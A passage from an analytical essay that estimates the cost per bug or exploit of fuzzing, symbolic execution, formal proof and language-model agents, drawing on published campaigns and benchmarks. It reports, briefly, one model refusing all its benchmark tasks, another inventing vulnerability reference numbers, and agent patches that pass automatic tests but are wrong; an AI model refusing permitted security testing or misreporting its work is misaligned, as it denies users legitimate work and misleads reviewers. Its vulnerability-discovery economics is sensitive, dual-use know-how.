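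Microsoft's analysis also shows why nobody can extrapolate a fuzzing curve very far. A program may contain a second group of bugs so rare that they don't visibly affect the curve until the fuzzer has run long enough to start hitting them. Similarly, code coverage in Böhme and Falk's libxml2 campaigns grew steadily against the logarithm of machine time, then began to grow along a steeper line. Extrapolating from the data before that point would have underestimated later coverage.

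### From machine-hours to dollars

Google has published the size of its fuzzing clusters, which makes a rough estimate possible. Böhme and Falk say that Google had used more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in open-source projects. *Open sourcing ClusterFuzz* (Arya, Chang and colleagues, February 2019) gives the same bug totals, but describes ClusterFuzz, the system behind OSS-Fuzz, as running on 25,000 cores, which are individual processors, not whole machines.

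December 2016 to February 2019 is about 19,000 hours. At an assumed $0.04 per core-hour, the estimate is:

```
25,000 cores × 19,000 hours × $0.04 = $19 million
$19 million / 27,000 bugs = about $700 per bug
```

Counting the hours up to November 2020, when Böhme and Falk's paper was published, would give about $1,300 per bug, but the bug totals would then be nearly two years out of date. Roughly $1,000 per bug is therefore reasonable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

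The estimated cost per bug depends heavily on the assumptions. Google does much of its fuzzing on preemptible machines, which are cheaper because the cloud provider can take them back at any time. At $0.01 per core-hour, the cost would be about $180 per bug. The cost could also be higher, because Google developed ClusterFuzz over eight years and some of the 16,000 Chrome bugs date from before December 2016. If all 25,000 cores had run for the full eight years, the cost would be about $2,600 per bug. That is too high, since the cluster started out much smaller. Chromium's *Fuzzing for Security* (2012) reports 95 vulnerabilities found in a few months on several hundred virtual machines.

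These prices are per bug, and most bugs aren't vulnerabilities. According to Arya and Chang, Google's fuzzers had found 40,000 bugs by the end of 2019, including more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in Chrome and 3,500 in OSS-Fuzz projects. Running 25,000 cores for three years would cost about $26 million at $0.04 per core-hour, or about $660 per bug and $3,100 per vulnerability.

Two older campaigns give similar figures. Google's *Fuzzing at scale* (2011) describes using 2,000 cores for four weeks on Adobe's Flash Player, one week to select a good set of sample files and three to fuzz. Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014) fuzzed FFmpeg for two years, starting with 500 cores and later using 2,000. FFmpeg's developers made 1,120 fixes as a result, though each round of fuzzing typically produced fewer crashes than the one before. The table prices every campaign at $0.04 per core-hour, so it compares machine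 time rather than what Google paid.

| Campaign | Machine time | Findings | Machine cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Player, 2011 | 2,000 cores, 4 weeks | 106 security bugs | $510 |
| FFmpeg, 2012–2014 | 500 to 2,000 cores, 2 years | 1,120 fixes | $310–$1,250 |
| ClusterFuzz, 2016–2019 | 25,000 cores, 26 months | 27,000 bugs | $700 |
| OSS-Fuzz, 2023–2025 | 100,000 virtual machines, 27 months | 22,000 bugs fixed | $3,600 |

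The last row comes from subtracting one published total from another. In February 2023, Google (2023) reported that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix 8,800 vulnerabilities and 28,000 bugs across 850 projects. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* lists totals of over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. The service therefore helped to fix about 4,200 more vulnerabilities and 22,000 more bugs in those 27 months. The number of machines comes from a copy of ClusterFuzz's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

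On these numbers, each recent vulnerability cost about $19,000 in machine time. This is the least reliable estimate here because it assumes that all 100,000 virtual machines ran constantly and had one core each. At $0.01 per core-hour, the cost falls to about $4,700 per vulnerability and $900 per bug.

We can't tell from the published totals how much of the rise from $700 to $3,600 per bug comes from the exponential cost of finding new bugs. OSS-Fuzz was fixing bugs about twice as fast after February 2023 as it had on average before. New projects, new fuzz targets and changed code all added bugs to find, and Google may also have been using far more machines. The recent average is still a better estimate of what the next bug will cost than the lifetime average.

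### Writing targets and sorting crashes

None of these dollar figures includes people's time. ClusterFuzz automates most of the process, but according to Arya and Chang, people still have to write the fuzzers and fix the bugs. A simple fuzz target can be as short as five lines of code, but a black-box fuzzer for a complicated format, such as web pages, can take more than a thousand.

Google's rewards for helping to add projects to OSS-Fuzz give some idea of what this work is worth. By February 2023, Google had paid over $600,000 to more than 65 contributors, or roughly $9,000 each. It also raised the maximum reward per project from $20,000 to $30,000. If adding each of the 850 projects took between $5,000 and $20,000 worth of work, this would add about $150 to $600 to the cost of each of the 28,000 bugs fixed by then, which is similar to many of the estimates for machine time. This cost is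 mostly fixed, like that of an agent's harness.

Sorting crashes takes time because one bug can crash a program in many ways. In the Flash campaign, Google found about 400 crashes that looked different. Adobe's first review reduced them to 106 security bugs, and later work found more duplicates, so about 80 code changes fixed them all. At $0.04 per core-hour, the campaign cost about $130 for each of the 400 crashes and $670 per code change. Nobody checked how many of the crashes an attacker could exploit.

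ClusterFuzz now automates much of this sorting. It groups similar crashes by comparing the functions that were running when the program crashed. It then shortens the input that caused each crash, looks for the code change that introduced the bug and files a report. Later it checks whether the fix worked. This greatly reduces the hours people spend on each report, but somebody still has to understand the bug and decide whether it matters.

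Many fuzzing bugs matter little for security. Ding and Le Goues found that 52% belonged to types that mainly make a program crash or stop responding. Some of these were also among the 13% that were flaky, meaning that the same input didn't reliably trigger them. Developers had left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed. Only 438 of the 23,907 bugs, about 2%, were buffer overflow writes, the type of flaw that Mythos Preview exploited in FreeBSD. If the same share applied to the bugs in the $700 estimate, and the whole campaign's cost were assigned to buffer overflow writes, each one would have cost about $38,000 of machine time.

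For a defender deciding when to stop, the marginal cost matters more than these averages. Microsoft's rule is to keep fuzzing until the cost of finding and handling the next bug exceeds the cost of responding to a vulnerability multiplied by the chance that a response will be needed. If a response costs $100,000, the chance is 10% and handling a bug costs $1,000, the team should be willing to spend up to $9,000 on machine time to find the next bug.

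If the first bug cost $9 and each doubling of total spending found one more, the team would stop after 11 bugs and about $9,200. It would have paid an average of about $840 per bug, but the twelfth would cost another $9,200.

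## What symbolic execution and formal proof cost

Symbolic execution can calculate inputs that a fuzzer would rarely hit by chance, but it uses far more computation per test. A formal proof can show that a program has no flaws of a given class, and most of its cost is people's time.

### From a path to a formula

*Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar) gives the example of a function that adds 3 to a 32-bit input x and crashes if the result is 13. A random x has about one chance in 4.3 billion of causing the crash. A symbolic execution tool might start with x = 0, which doesn't crash, and record the condition that sent the program down the safe branch, x + 3 ≠ 13. It then reverses the condition to x + 3 = 13 and uses a solver to find x = 10, which causes the crash on the next test.

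A real path has many conditions. To leave the path at its third branch, the tool keeps the first two conditions and reverses the third:

```
c1 AND c2 AND (NOT c3)
```

Any solution is an input that follows the old path to the third branch and then goes the other way. If there is no solution, no such input exists. SAGE, the Microsoft tool that Bounimova and colleagues built, tries this for every condition on the path, so one slow symbolic execution can produce thousands of tests. It runs them all, picks the one that reached the most new code, and repeats the process with that input.

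### Where the time goes

In one sample run, SAGE followed a large Office application as it read a 47-kilobyte file. The path had 25,958 conditions to reverse, and only 2,980 of them led to a new test. Symbolic execution took 2,745 seconds and solving took 953:

```
(2,745 + 953) / 2,980 = 1.24 seconds per new test
```

That excludes the time to run the tests. The solver accounted for about a quarter of the total, because most of its queries were easy. Across about 300 Windows applications, 90% of symbolic executions had an average solving time of a tenth of a second or less. In the Office run, following the program instruction by instruction took more time than solving.

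The balance changes when a tool tries to handle path explosion. *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) describes a seven-line program that reads 100 characters and fails if exactly 75 of them are the letter B. Each character creates a two-way branch, so the program has 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Four existing tools failed to find the bug within an hour.

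Their own tool, MergePoint, found the bug in 47 seconds by merging the two sides of each branch into one formula. It writes the count after each character as "the old count plus one if the character is B, otherwise the old count", so it doesn't need a separate path for each case. But the merged formulas are harder to solve. On 1,023 Linux programs, merging raised the solver's share of the time from 19% to 63%. It also raised the number of bugs found from 76 to 148, so merging was worthwhile on average, although MergePoint covered less code in 206 of the programs.

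Symbolic execution also takes a lot of engineers' time, because someone has to describe what each processor instruction and operating system call does to a symbolic value. Intel-style processors have over a thousand instructions, and SAGE did not handle all of them. If a description is wrong, the solver's input may send the program down a different path from the one predicted. In one session, 62% of SAGE's 300 runs had failures in symbolic execution, mostly because Microsoft had changed its compiler. The team's fix reduced this to 11% in the next session. A fuzzer that only detects crashes needs far less of this upkeep.

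### What Microsoft got for 500 machine-years

SAGE ran for more than 500 machine-years between 2007 and 2013. At the $0.04 per core-hour used for the fuzzing estimates, that comes to:

```
500 × 8,760 hours × $0.04 = $175,000 per core in each machine
```

The machines had several cores each. If each had eight, the total would be about $1.4 million. Nobody outside Microsoft can calculate a cost per bug from this, because Bounimova and colleagues could not reveal how many crashes SAGE found.

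SAGE, Microsoft's symbolic execution tool, reportedly found about a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft typically ran it last, so the other tools had already missed those bugs. This is good evidence that symbolic execution was worth adding after cheaper methods, but much weaker evidence for using it instead of them. A single security patch for more than a billion PCs could cost millions of dollars, so preventing one might have paid for all of SAGE's machine time.

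SAGE's returns also diminished. In a three-week session on more than 200 programs, SAGE found the most new crashes in the first few days, with smaller peaks on days 13 and 21.

### Bugs for 28 cents

Avgerinos and colleagues do give a dollar figure. They ran MergePoint on 33,248 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, for less than 15 minutes per program in each experiment. It found 11,687 distinct bugs, and the researchers confirmed working exploits for 152. They estimated that the same work on rented Amazon machines would have cost $0.28 per bug:

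```
11,687 × $0.28 = $3,272
$3,272 / 152   = $21.50 per confirmed exploit
$3,272 / 162   = $20.20 per bug fixed so far
```

Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, repeats the 28 cents and gives $21 per exploit, but reports 13,875 bugs and 250 exploits. Those counts would give about $16 per exploit, so the $21 probably comes from the earlier counts. The machine time is also uncertain, because the 2014 paper reports 18 CPU-months in one place and about 65,000 hours, five times as much, in another.

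Even at five times the price, these exploits would be very cheap, mainly because of their targets. The tool attacked programs through the command line, local files and typed input. Taking over a program that the attacker can already run often gains them nothing, unless the program has special privileges. The researchers also searched every program they could get and kept any that they could exploit, whereas an attacker usually needs an exploit for a specific target. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of finding exploitable bugs in software that few people have tested, but not of the cost of breaking into a well-defended system.

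ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes a later test that comes closer to the harder case. The company ran Mayhem, a commercial descendant of this research, on a program built around libbfd, a library that others had already fuzzed heavily. Mayhem found over ten bugs in about 60 hours on an eight-thread workstation. If each thread is priced as a core, the machine time comes to about $19, or less than $2 per bug. An engineer also triaged and reported the bugs each morning, and one hour of that work at $150 would cost far more than all the machine time.

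### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems found, exploited and patched flaws without human help. Mayhem won. Each system ran on its own supercomputer with 64 nodes, and Advanced HPC, which supplied the hardware, says that each node had two processors. That came to 1,280 cores per team. The start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* put the length of the final at about 9.2 hours:

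```
7 teams × 1,280 cores × 9.2 hours × $0.04 = $3,300
```

The whole programme had a budget of $55 million, according to Communications of the ACM, and the teams spent two years preparing. Machine time for the final was therefore less than 0.01% of the budget. As with an agent's harness, the software cost far less to run than to build.

Neither total gives a price for a real vulnerability. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, says in the Department of Defense's *DARPA* that the systems worked only on a very simple research operating system and small example services. The bugs were also less complex than real ones.

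The contest shows why it is hard to assign costs to one technique. Brumley reports that Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. But symbolic execution often reached a promising piece of code and passed it to the fuzzer, which then found the bug. Crediting fuzzing with all of those bugs would make it look cheaper than it was. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) also found the combination very effective, in tests of eight fuzzers on 20 targets that used over 80 years of processor time. Most of the software in that study contained artificial bugs, though, and real bugs may be harder or easier to reach.

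### How slow can a clever test be?

A systematic tool can avoid the repeated tests that slow random fuzzing down, but it has to analyse the program to do so. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculated how much longer each test can take before the analysis stops being worthwhile.

The analysis divides a program's possible inputs into groups, so that the inputs in each group either all trigger the same error or all trigger none. A random test takes one unit of time. An ideal systematic tool tests each group exactly once, in random order, taking c units of time per test. Both methods continue until the groups they have tested contain a share x of all possible inputs.

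Suppose there are 1,000 groups of equal size and x is 90%. The systematic tool needs 900 tests. Random testing needs about 2,300, because many of its tests land in groups it has already tried. The systematic tool is therefore faster only if c is below 2,300 / 900, or about 2.6.

Real groups vary in size, so Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper limit that holds for any program, provided x is at least about 63%:

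```
c ≤ 1 / (e·x − e·x²)

x = 0.9:  1 / (2.718 × 0.9 − 2.718 × 0.81) = 4.1
```

If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic tool that needs more than 41 milliseconds per test will be slower on average, even though it never repeats itself. A tool below that limit may still be slower, because the true limit can be lower. With equal groups, it was only 26 milliseconds. In simulations with x at 99%, the formula put the limit on c at about 37, but the true limit never exceeded 7.

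If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, SAGE's 1.24 seconds per test puts c far above the limit. But c is a ratio, and a large Office application may take much longer than 10 milliseconds to open a file. If opening the file took one second, each SAGE test would take about 2.24 seconds and c would be about 2.2, which is within the limit.

The 41-millisecond result is also for covering 90% of inputs, which is rarely the goal of someone looking for vulnerabilities, since a serious flaw may affect one input in a billion. Böhme and Paul give a second limit for finding as many errors as possible in a fixed time, which also applies to covering paths. In their example, the tester has an hour to test a program with a million paths, the least likely of which has a probability of one in 100 million. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic tool can take about one second per test, a hundred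 times as long. This limit is loose too, but in a simulation with many very rare errors, the systematic tool could also take up to 100 times as long.

Böhme's Never Work in Theory talk shows how much the speed of the program matters. A symbolic tool needs about three inputs to crash the program that fails on "bad!". Random testing needs 4 billion, but his machine could generate them in 6.3 seconds, so the symbolic tool would have to take less than about two seconds per input to be faster. If each run of the program took 10 milliseconds, random testing would take almost 500 days, and nearly any solver would be faster. Grey-box fuzzing is harder to beat on speed because it needs only about 10,000 inputs.

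### Paying for the absence of flaws

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every possible input. A separate program, called a proof checker, verifies each step. Because a successful proof doesn't produce a list of vulnerabilities, its cost is usually measured per line of code rather than per finding.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small operating-system core. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes proofs that its C code behaves as its specification requires, that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules. An overflow like the one in FreeBSD would contradict the first proof. But the guarantee covers only what is in the specification. Software can be free of implementation flaws and still do the wrong thing because of its design,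 as Spring (2023) points out in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the work at about 25 person-years, including design, code, documentation, new research and new tools. The group thinks that doing it again would take less than 10. It compares this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional high-level security certification, or about $8.7 million for seL4, which implies roughly 8,700 lines. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the costs would be:

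```
25 person-years: $5 million / 8,700 lines = $575 per line
10 person-years: $2 million / 8,700 lines = $230 per line
```

The team's own estimate falls between these. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the project, gives a cost of less than $400 per line for seL4's design, code and proof, excluding one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof, cost a third to a half as much. If seL4 cost $400 per line, Pistachio would have cost $133 to $200, and verification would have added $200 to $267 per line, or $1.7 million to $2.3 million for the whole of seL4.

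If each vulnerability would have cost $100,000 to deal with, the proof would need to prevent about 17 to 23 of them to pay for itself. If each would have required a patch costing millions, like those Microsoft worried about, preventing one or two would be enough. This favours proof for small components that much other software depends on. At $400 per line, a million-line program would cost $400 million, and even that may be too low for existing code, since Spring notes that verification is easier when the program and its proof are developed together.

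Reusing a proof can save a lot of work, as the drop from 25 person-years to under 10 suggests, but adapting it still takes effort. The seL4 team had tools for checking that the compiled kernel matched its C code on 32-bit Arm processors. These tools also use solvers, and the number of states to consider grows exponentially with the processor's word size. The team therefore had to overcome serious scaling problems to move to 64-bit RISC-V processors, according to microkerneldude. Proofs also need maintenance, because a proof applies to one version of the code and a change can break it. The per-line figures above cover building the kernel, so a budget for software that changes often should include proof repair separately.

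All of these costs date from before language models could write much of a proof. Proof is a good task for a model because the checker can automatically test whether each proof is valid, though people still have to decide whether the specification describes the right properties.

The comparison with Pistachio gives a rough limit on the savings. If ordinary design and coding make up a third to a half of the effort of building a verified kernel, then eliminating the proof work would cut the total by a half to two-thirds. Larger savings would require AI to reduce the design and coding work as well. Savings should be measured against the 10 person-years, since experience and existing tools had already removed most of the original 25.

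## What language-model agents cost

Published costs for agents' work range from about $16 for a suspected flaw to about $100,000 for one attack on a cryptographic scheme. The targets differ greatly, and people count different things. The most detailed accounts come from a competition in which seven teams searched for the same flaws at the same time.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA held the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven teams had built systems that combined language models with fuzzers and other tools, which ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java, such as curl and Wireshark. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud machines and $50,000 on models.

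To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise fail, so the organisers could check the proof automatically. Systems also scored points for patches, for judging whether a bug report was genuine, and for bundles, which link proofs, patches or reports about the same flaw.

Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, puts the teams' total spending at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on models. Carney, who managed the programme, also gives a cost of about $152 per "task success", and a success could be a proof, a patch, a judged report or a bundle. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) calls the same figure the average cost per competition task and compares it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. A reader could easily take $152 for the price of a vulnerability,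 which was far higher:

```
$359,000 / 54 planted flaws found   = $6,648
$359,000 / 43 planted flaws patched = $8,349
```

It isn't clear how Carney arrived at $152. If it is the total spending divided by the number of successes, there must have been about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only about 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and their accuracy rates imply that roughly 430 were correct. Repeated proofs of the same flaw may have counted as separate successes, since the teams made about 2,950 submissions including duplicates, and one system, Lacrosse, produced over 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources. Carney may instead have divided only the model bill, which would imply about 540 successes. The total spending comes to about $830 for each of the roughly 430 correct submissions.

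The $6,648 figure, by contrast, includes the cost of finding many flaws several times, because seven systems were looking for the same ones. The table uses the spending that Zhang and colleagues report for each team. The numbers of proofs and patches are each team's non-duplicate submissions multiplied by that team's accuracy.

| Team | Total spend | Flaws proved | Cost per flaw | Correct patches | Cost per patch |
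|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 43 | $2,400 | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 28 | $1,400 | 19 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | 34 | $940 | 20 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 28 | $2,700 | 14 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | 28 | $2,100 | 11 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 41 | $970 | 3 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 1 | $7,800 | 1 | $7,800 |

Apart from Lacrosse, the teams paid between about $900 and $2,700 per flaw. These figures slightly overstate the cost of discovery because they include patching. They also partly reflect reliability. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped showing activity partway through the final, so they missed later flaws but probably also stopped spending. Team Atlanta won and spent the most, mostly because its system kept working until the end.

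The final is a poor guide to what models cost, because more than three-quarters of the money went on machines. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzing and spent only $1,100 on models, yet it proved almost as many flaws as the winner. Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the fuzz targets that led to planted flaws, and it found 34 of the 63. That took 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost about $360 at $0.04 per hour, or roughly $10 per flaw. But unlike the competitors, they already knew which fuzz targets to run.

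The teams' systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer had missed, 14 of them in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues credit these finds mainly to the models. Dividing the whole model bill among the 22 flaws gives about $3,700 each, which is probably too high because the models also wrote patches.

DARPA first announced that the organisers had planted 70 flaws, and later corrected this to 63. The number of planted flaws the systems found (54) and patched (43) did not change, so the share found rose from 77% to 86%, the share patched rose from 61% to 68%, and the cost per flaw stayed the same. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 by Zhang and colleagues' count. Including these lowers the overall cost per flaw to between $4,500 and $5,000.

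Patches cost much more to check than to generate. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave two agents a crashing input for each planted flaw and asked for a fix. The agents used $341 of model time between them and produced valid patches for 36 of the 63 flaws. Checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks, which would cost about $12,000 at $150 an hour. The manual check was necessary because 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's passed every automatic test but were wrong.

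The $359,000 cost of running the final also leaves out two years of development. The top three prizes alone totaled $8.5 million, about 24 times as much. The final used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, so the costs of a similar contest today could be quite different.

### What a search buys

Outside the competition, most figures come from one team describing one campaign. In early 2026 Anthropic ran Mythos Preview several hundred times on FFmpeg for roughly $10,000. Carlini and colleagues used the same simple harness as for OpenBSD, with no human help after the first prompt and AddressSanitizer as the oracle. The model found several important vulnerabilities in addition to the counting mistake from 2003.

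Carlini and colleagues don't give the total number of findings, so this campaign's cost per vulnerability is unknown. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of them by April 2026, which would give about $3,300 per fix, but many more reports had yet to reach the developers. If "several hundred" runs means 500, each run cost about $20, close to the average for OpenBSD. $20 per file is therefore a reasonable first guess for searching mature C code with Mythos Preview at its original price.

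Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, tried to repeat Anthropic's discovery with models that anyone can use. He reports on the APNIC Blog that one run of his workflow on a medium-sized codebase uses about 10 million tokens and costs $30 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or $150 with Claude Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, used an average of 27 million tokens over five runs, but its tokens are cheaper, so the cost was about the same as with Sonnet.

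These are prices per run. Provos found previously unreported flaws and significant bugs in four widely used projects, but he doesn't say how many runs that took. For OpenBSD, he pointed the workflow at code he knew contained the flaw, so the right comparison is the $50 cost of Anthropic's successful run, not the $20,000 cost of its whole search.

Provos also had to help. The first run identified the OpenBSD flaw by reading the code but couldn't demonstrate it, so he steered Opus 4.6 until it reproduced the crash. After he improved the workflow, later runs found flaws without steering. One of them still needed his guidance to demonstrate a flaw in full, and he assessed the severity of another flaw with help from a stronger model. Eight hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour would add $1,600, more than ten times the cost of an Opus run.

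Revelio, the add-on that Lu and Chen tested, comes from a team that also uses it as a complete search tool. Hou, Wang and colleagues, in *Revelio*, ran it on nine randomly selected projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed heavily. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file and suggested possible flaws. Sonnet 4.6 then tried to write an input that would trigger each one, with memory-error detectors and similar tools as the oracle. The scan took about an hour per project and cost roughly $300 in total:

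```
$300 / 19 potential flaws           = $16
$300 / 14 confirmed by hand         = $21
$300 / 5 confirmed by maintainers   = $60
```

If someone spent an hour on each of the 19 candidates at $150 an hour, the total would rise to $3,150, or $225 for each flaw confirmed by hand and $630 for each one confirmed by maintainers. Hou and colleagues chose the projects at random, so these figures are less likely than most to reflect a lucky choice of target. The sample is small, though, and one more flaw confirmed by maintainers would lower the $630 figure by a sixth.

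The lowest well-known cost per confirmed flaw comes from a search of plugins for WordPress, the website software. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes a system that researchers at TrendAI and CHT Security built in three days. The system found more than 300 critical zero-days in 72 hours of scanning. It installed each plugin and tested every suspected flaw through a web browser, and people then verified all the findings. Steven Yu, one of the researchers, puts the average cost at about $20 per vulnerability.

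Verification cost more than the search. Yu's team spent 30 to 60 minutes verifying each flaw, or $75 to $150 at $150 an hour. Including the search, each confirmed flaw cost about $95 to $170. Verifying 300 flaws takes 150 to 300 hours, after a three-day scan.

The figure of $20 per flaw is also hard to reconcile with the token count. At that price, 300 flaws cost $6,000, and the system logged about 222 million tokens, which works out to $27 per million. That is more than Claude Opus 5's price of $25 per million output tokens, and most of an agent's tokens are usually input tokens, which cost less. The $20 may therefore include other costs, or the log may be incomplete. At an average of $5 per million tokens, the search would have cost less than $4 per flaw.

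Yu warns against applying the figure to other software. There are more than a million WordPress plugins, many written by unpaid volunteers with no security budget, and their code quality varies widely. As with MergePoint's 28-cent bugs, the researchers could count any flaw they found. Someone who needs a flaw in one particular plugin might pay much more, or find nothing.

At the expensive end, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model worked for about 60 hours in a multi-agent setup, and the tokens cost about $100,000. A researcher who wasn't a specialist in lattices, the mathematics HAWK depends on, gave occasional guidance on managing the project. Anthropic spent about the same on an attack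 on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The model found this attack by itself after a researcher built the harness.

These attacks cost about 5,000 times as much to find as a WordPress flaw, but they are new results in cryptography, and a weakness in a scheme's design affects every program that uses it. However, neither attack endangers any system in use, and the one on HAWK still requires an impractical amount of computing for its larger key sizes. The balance between labor and token costs is also reversed, since a week of a researcher's time at $200 an hour would cost $8,000, less than a tenth of the model bill.

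### Large budgets that found little

The few failures teams have reported are especially useful. The most careful test involves business-logic vulnerabilities, which let users break a rule specific to one application. An agent has to infer the intended rule itself. In one example, a user with limited rights could create an access token in an administrator's name.

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 132 such flaws from real software, disguised so that agents wouldn't recognise the product. A hidden check in each application detected whether the agent had achieved the forbidden effect. Six agents each tried every task twice, once with the source code and once without, with limits of $5 and 20 minutes per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 61 of 264 attempts (23%).

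Those limits put a ceiling on the cost per success:

```
Opus 4.8:   264 attempts × $5 / 61     = $22 at most
All agents: 1,584 attempts × $5 / 231  = $34 at most
```

The low average cost covers both easy tasks and tasks that no agent completed. Together, the agents found 63 of the 132 flaws, so the results don't show what finding the other 69 would cost.

Yang and colleagues then took ten of the unsolved flaws, raised the limits to $50 and 60 minutes, and added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the 160 attempts succeeded, covering three of the ten flaws. Five of the eight finished within the original limits, so a second try or a better model would probably have been enough. The other three needed the larger budget.

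The providers' safeguards blocked 21 of the attempts. If the other 139 had all spent the full $50, they would have cost $6,950, or about $2,300 for each of the three. The true figure is lower because some attempts ran out of time before spending $50. GPT-5.6 Sol spent $27.62 and the full hour on one application, testing ideas about password resets and two-factor login, without finding the flaw. On another, it spent $13.18 and tried 10,000 identifiers by brute force, also without success.

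More searching helps only if the agent has correctly identified what to look for. In the main test, the most common cause of failure, at 35%, was that the agent never identified who should be denied access to what. In one of the longer runs, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, made 138 tool calls and kept returning to guesses about old vulnerabilities, some with invented reference numbers. An agent that has the access rules wrong can easily spend ten times as much money without correcting the error.

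This is decent evidence that a larger budget for a single run barely helps these models on these flaws. It is much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could find. Yang and colleagues chose the ten flaws because every agent had failed on them, and each model had only one attempt per setting. GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its tasks, so the test did not measure what it can do. Even $50 is tiny compared with the $20,000 Anthropic spent on OpenBSD.

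On 20 of the flaws, removing the disguise by restoring the software's name and version raised the success rate from 21% to 41%, which would roughly halve the cost per success. Attackers usually know what software they are attacking, so costs measured on disguised software may be too high for them. But some agents used the name to recall published vulnerabilities, which wouldn't help them find a zero-day. A benchmark of known flaws in named software could therefore make finding zero-days look about half as expensive as it is.

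Another agent failed more because of how it searched than because of what it could understand. PentesterLab (2026) summarises a test by Eddie Zhang on phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. The target was a real flaw, unpublished at the time, that let a logged-in user make the application load files it shouldn't. Strix, an autonomous security agent, worked for almost 12 hours, used 60 million tokens and missed it. At the average token prices in Provos's runs, those tokens would cost $180 with Sonnet 4.6 or $900 with Opus 4.6.

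A simpler harness found the flaw every time, using a model that Zhang ran on local hardware. It went through the code file by file, and almost every model he tried identified the flaw on reaching the right file. This took 120 million tokens, twice as many as the failed Strix run, but on a local machine the extra tokens cost little more than electricity. The Strix agent had probably never examined the right file properly, but an evaluator who saw only that run might conclude that the flaw was too difficult for current models to find at a cost of several hundred dollars.

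PentesterLab also describes a bot that Joseph Thacker and a colleague spent five months building to earn bug bounties. At one point the bot used 80% of its tokens trying to log in to websites. About 80% of its raw findings were false, and adding a second agent to disprove them reduced this to about 60%. If checking each finding takes an hour and costs $150, the second agent would cut the validation cost per genuine finding from $750 to $375. The bot eventually reported 126 vulnerabilities, of which 35 were duplicates and 14 were closed as informative or not applicable. The other 77 had been accepted or were still under review.

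### From a flaw to an exploit

An exploit is easier to check than most candidate reports because it either achieves the stated effect or doesn't, so agents can try many versions without a person judging each one. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The agents faced six scenarios with different goals and defences, and an automatic check ran each exploit to see whether it worked.

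Heelan's GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Heelan ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, and a run that reached the limit cost about $30 with Opus. If he did this for every scenario, the 120 runs cost at most about $3,600 in total, or $90 per exploit. The real average was probably lower, because the agents solved most scenarios in less than an hour.

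The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 a little over three hours and 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan was running four agents in parallel and estimates the true cost at closer to $150. As with the $50 OpenBSD run, though on a smaller scale, the price of the successful run leaves out the cost of the other runs.

QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at most a tenth as complex, so Heelan doesn't claim that his prices apply to browsers. Anthropic's Firefox experiment gives a better idea of browser costs. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws that the model had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had since patched. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost $4,000 in total, or about $10 each if there were 400.

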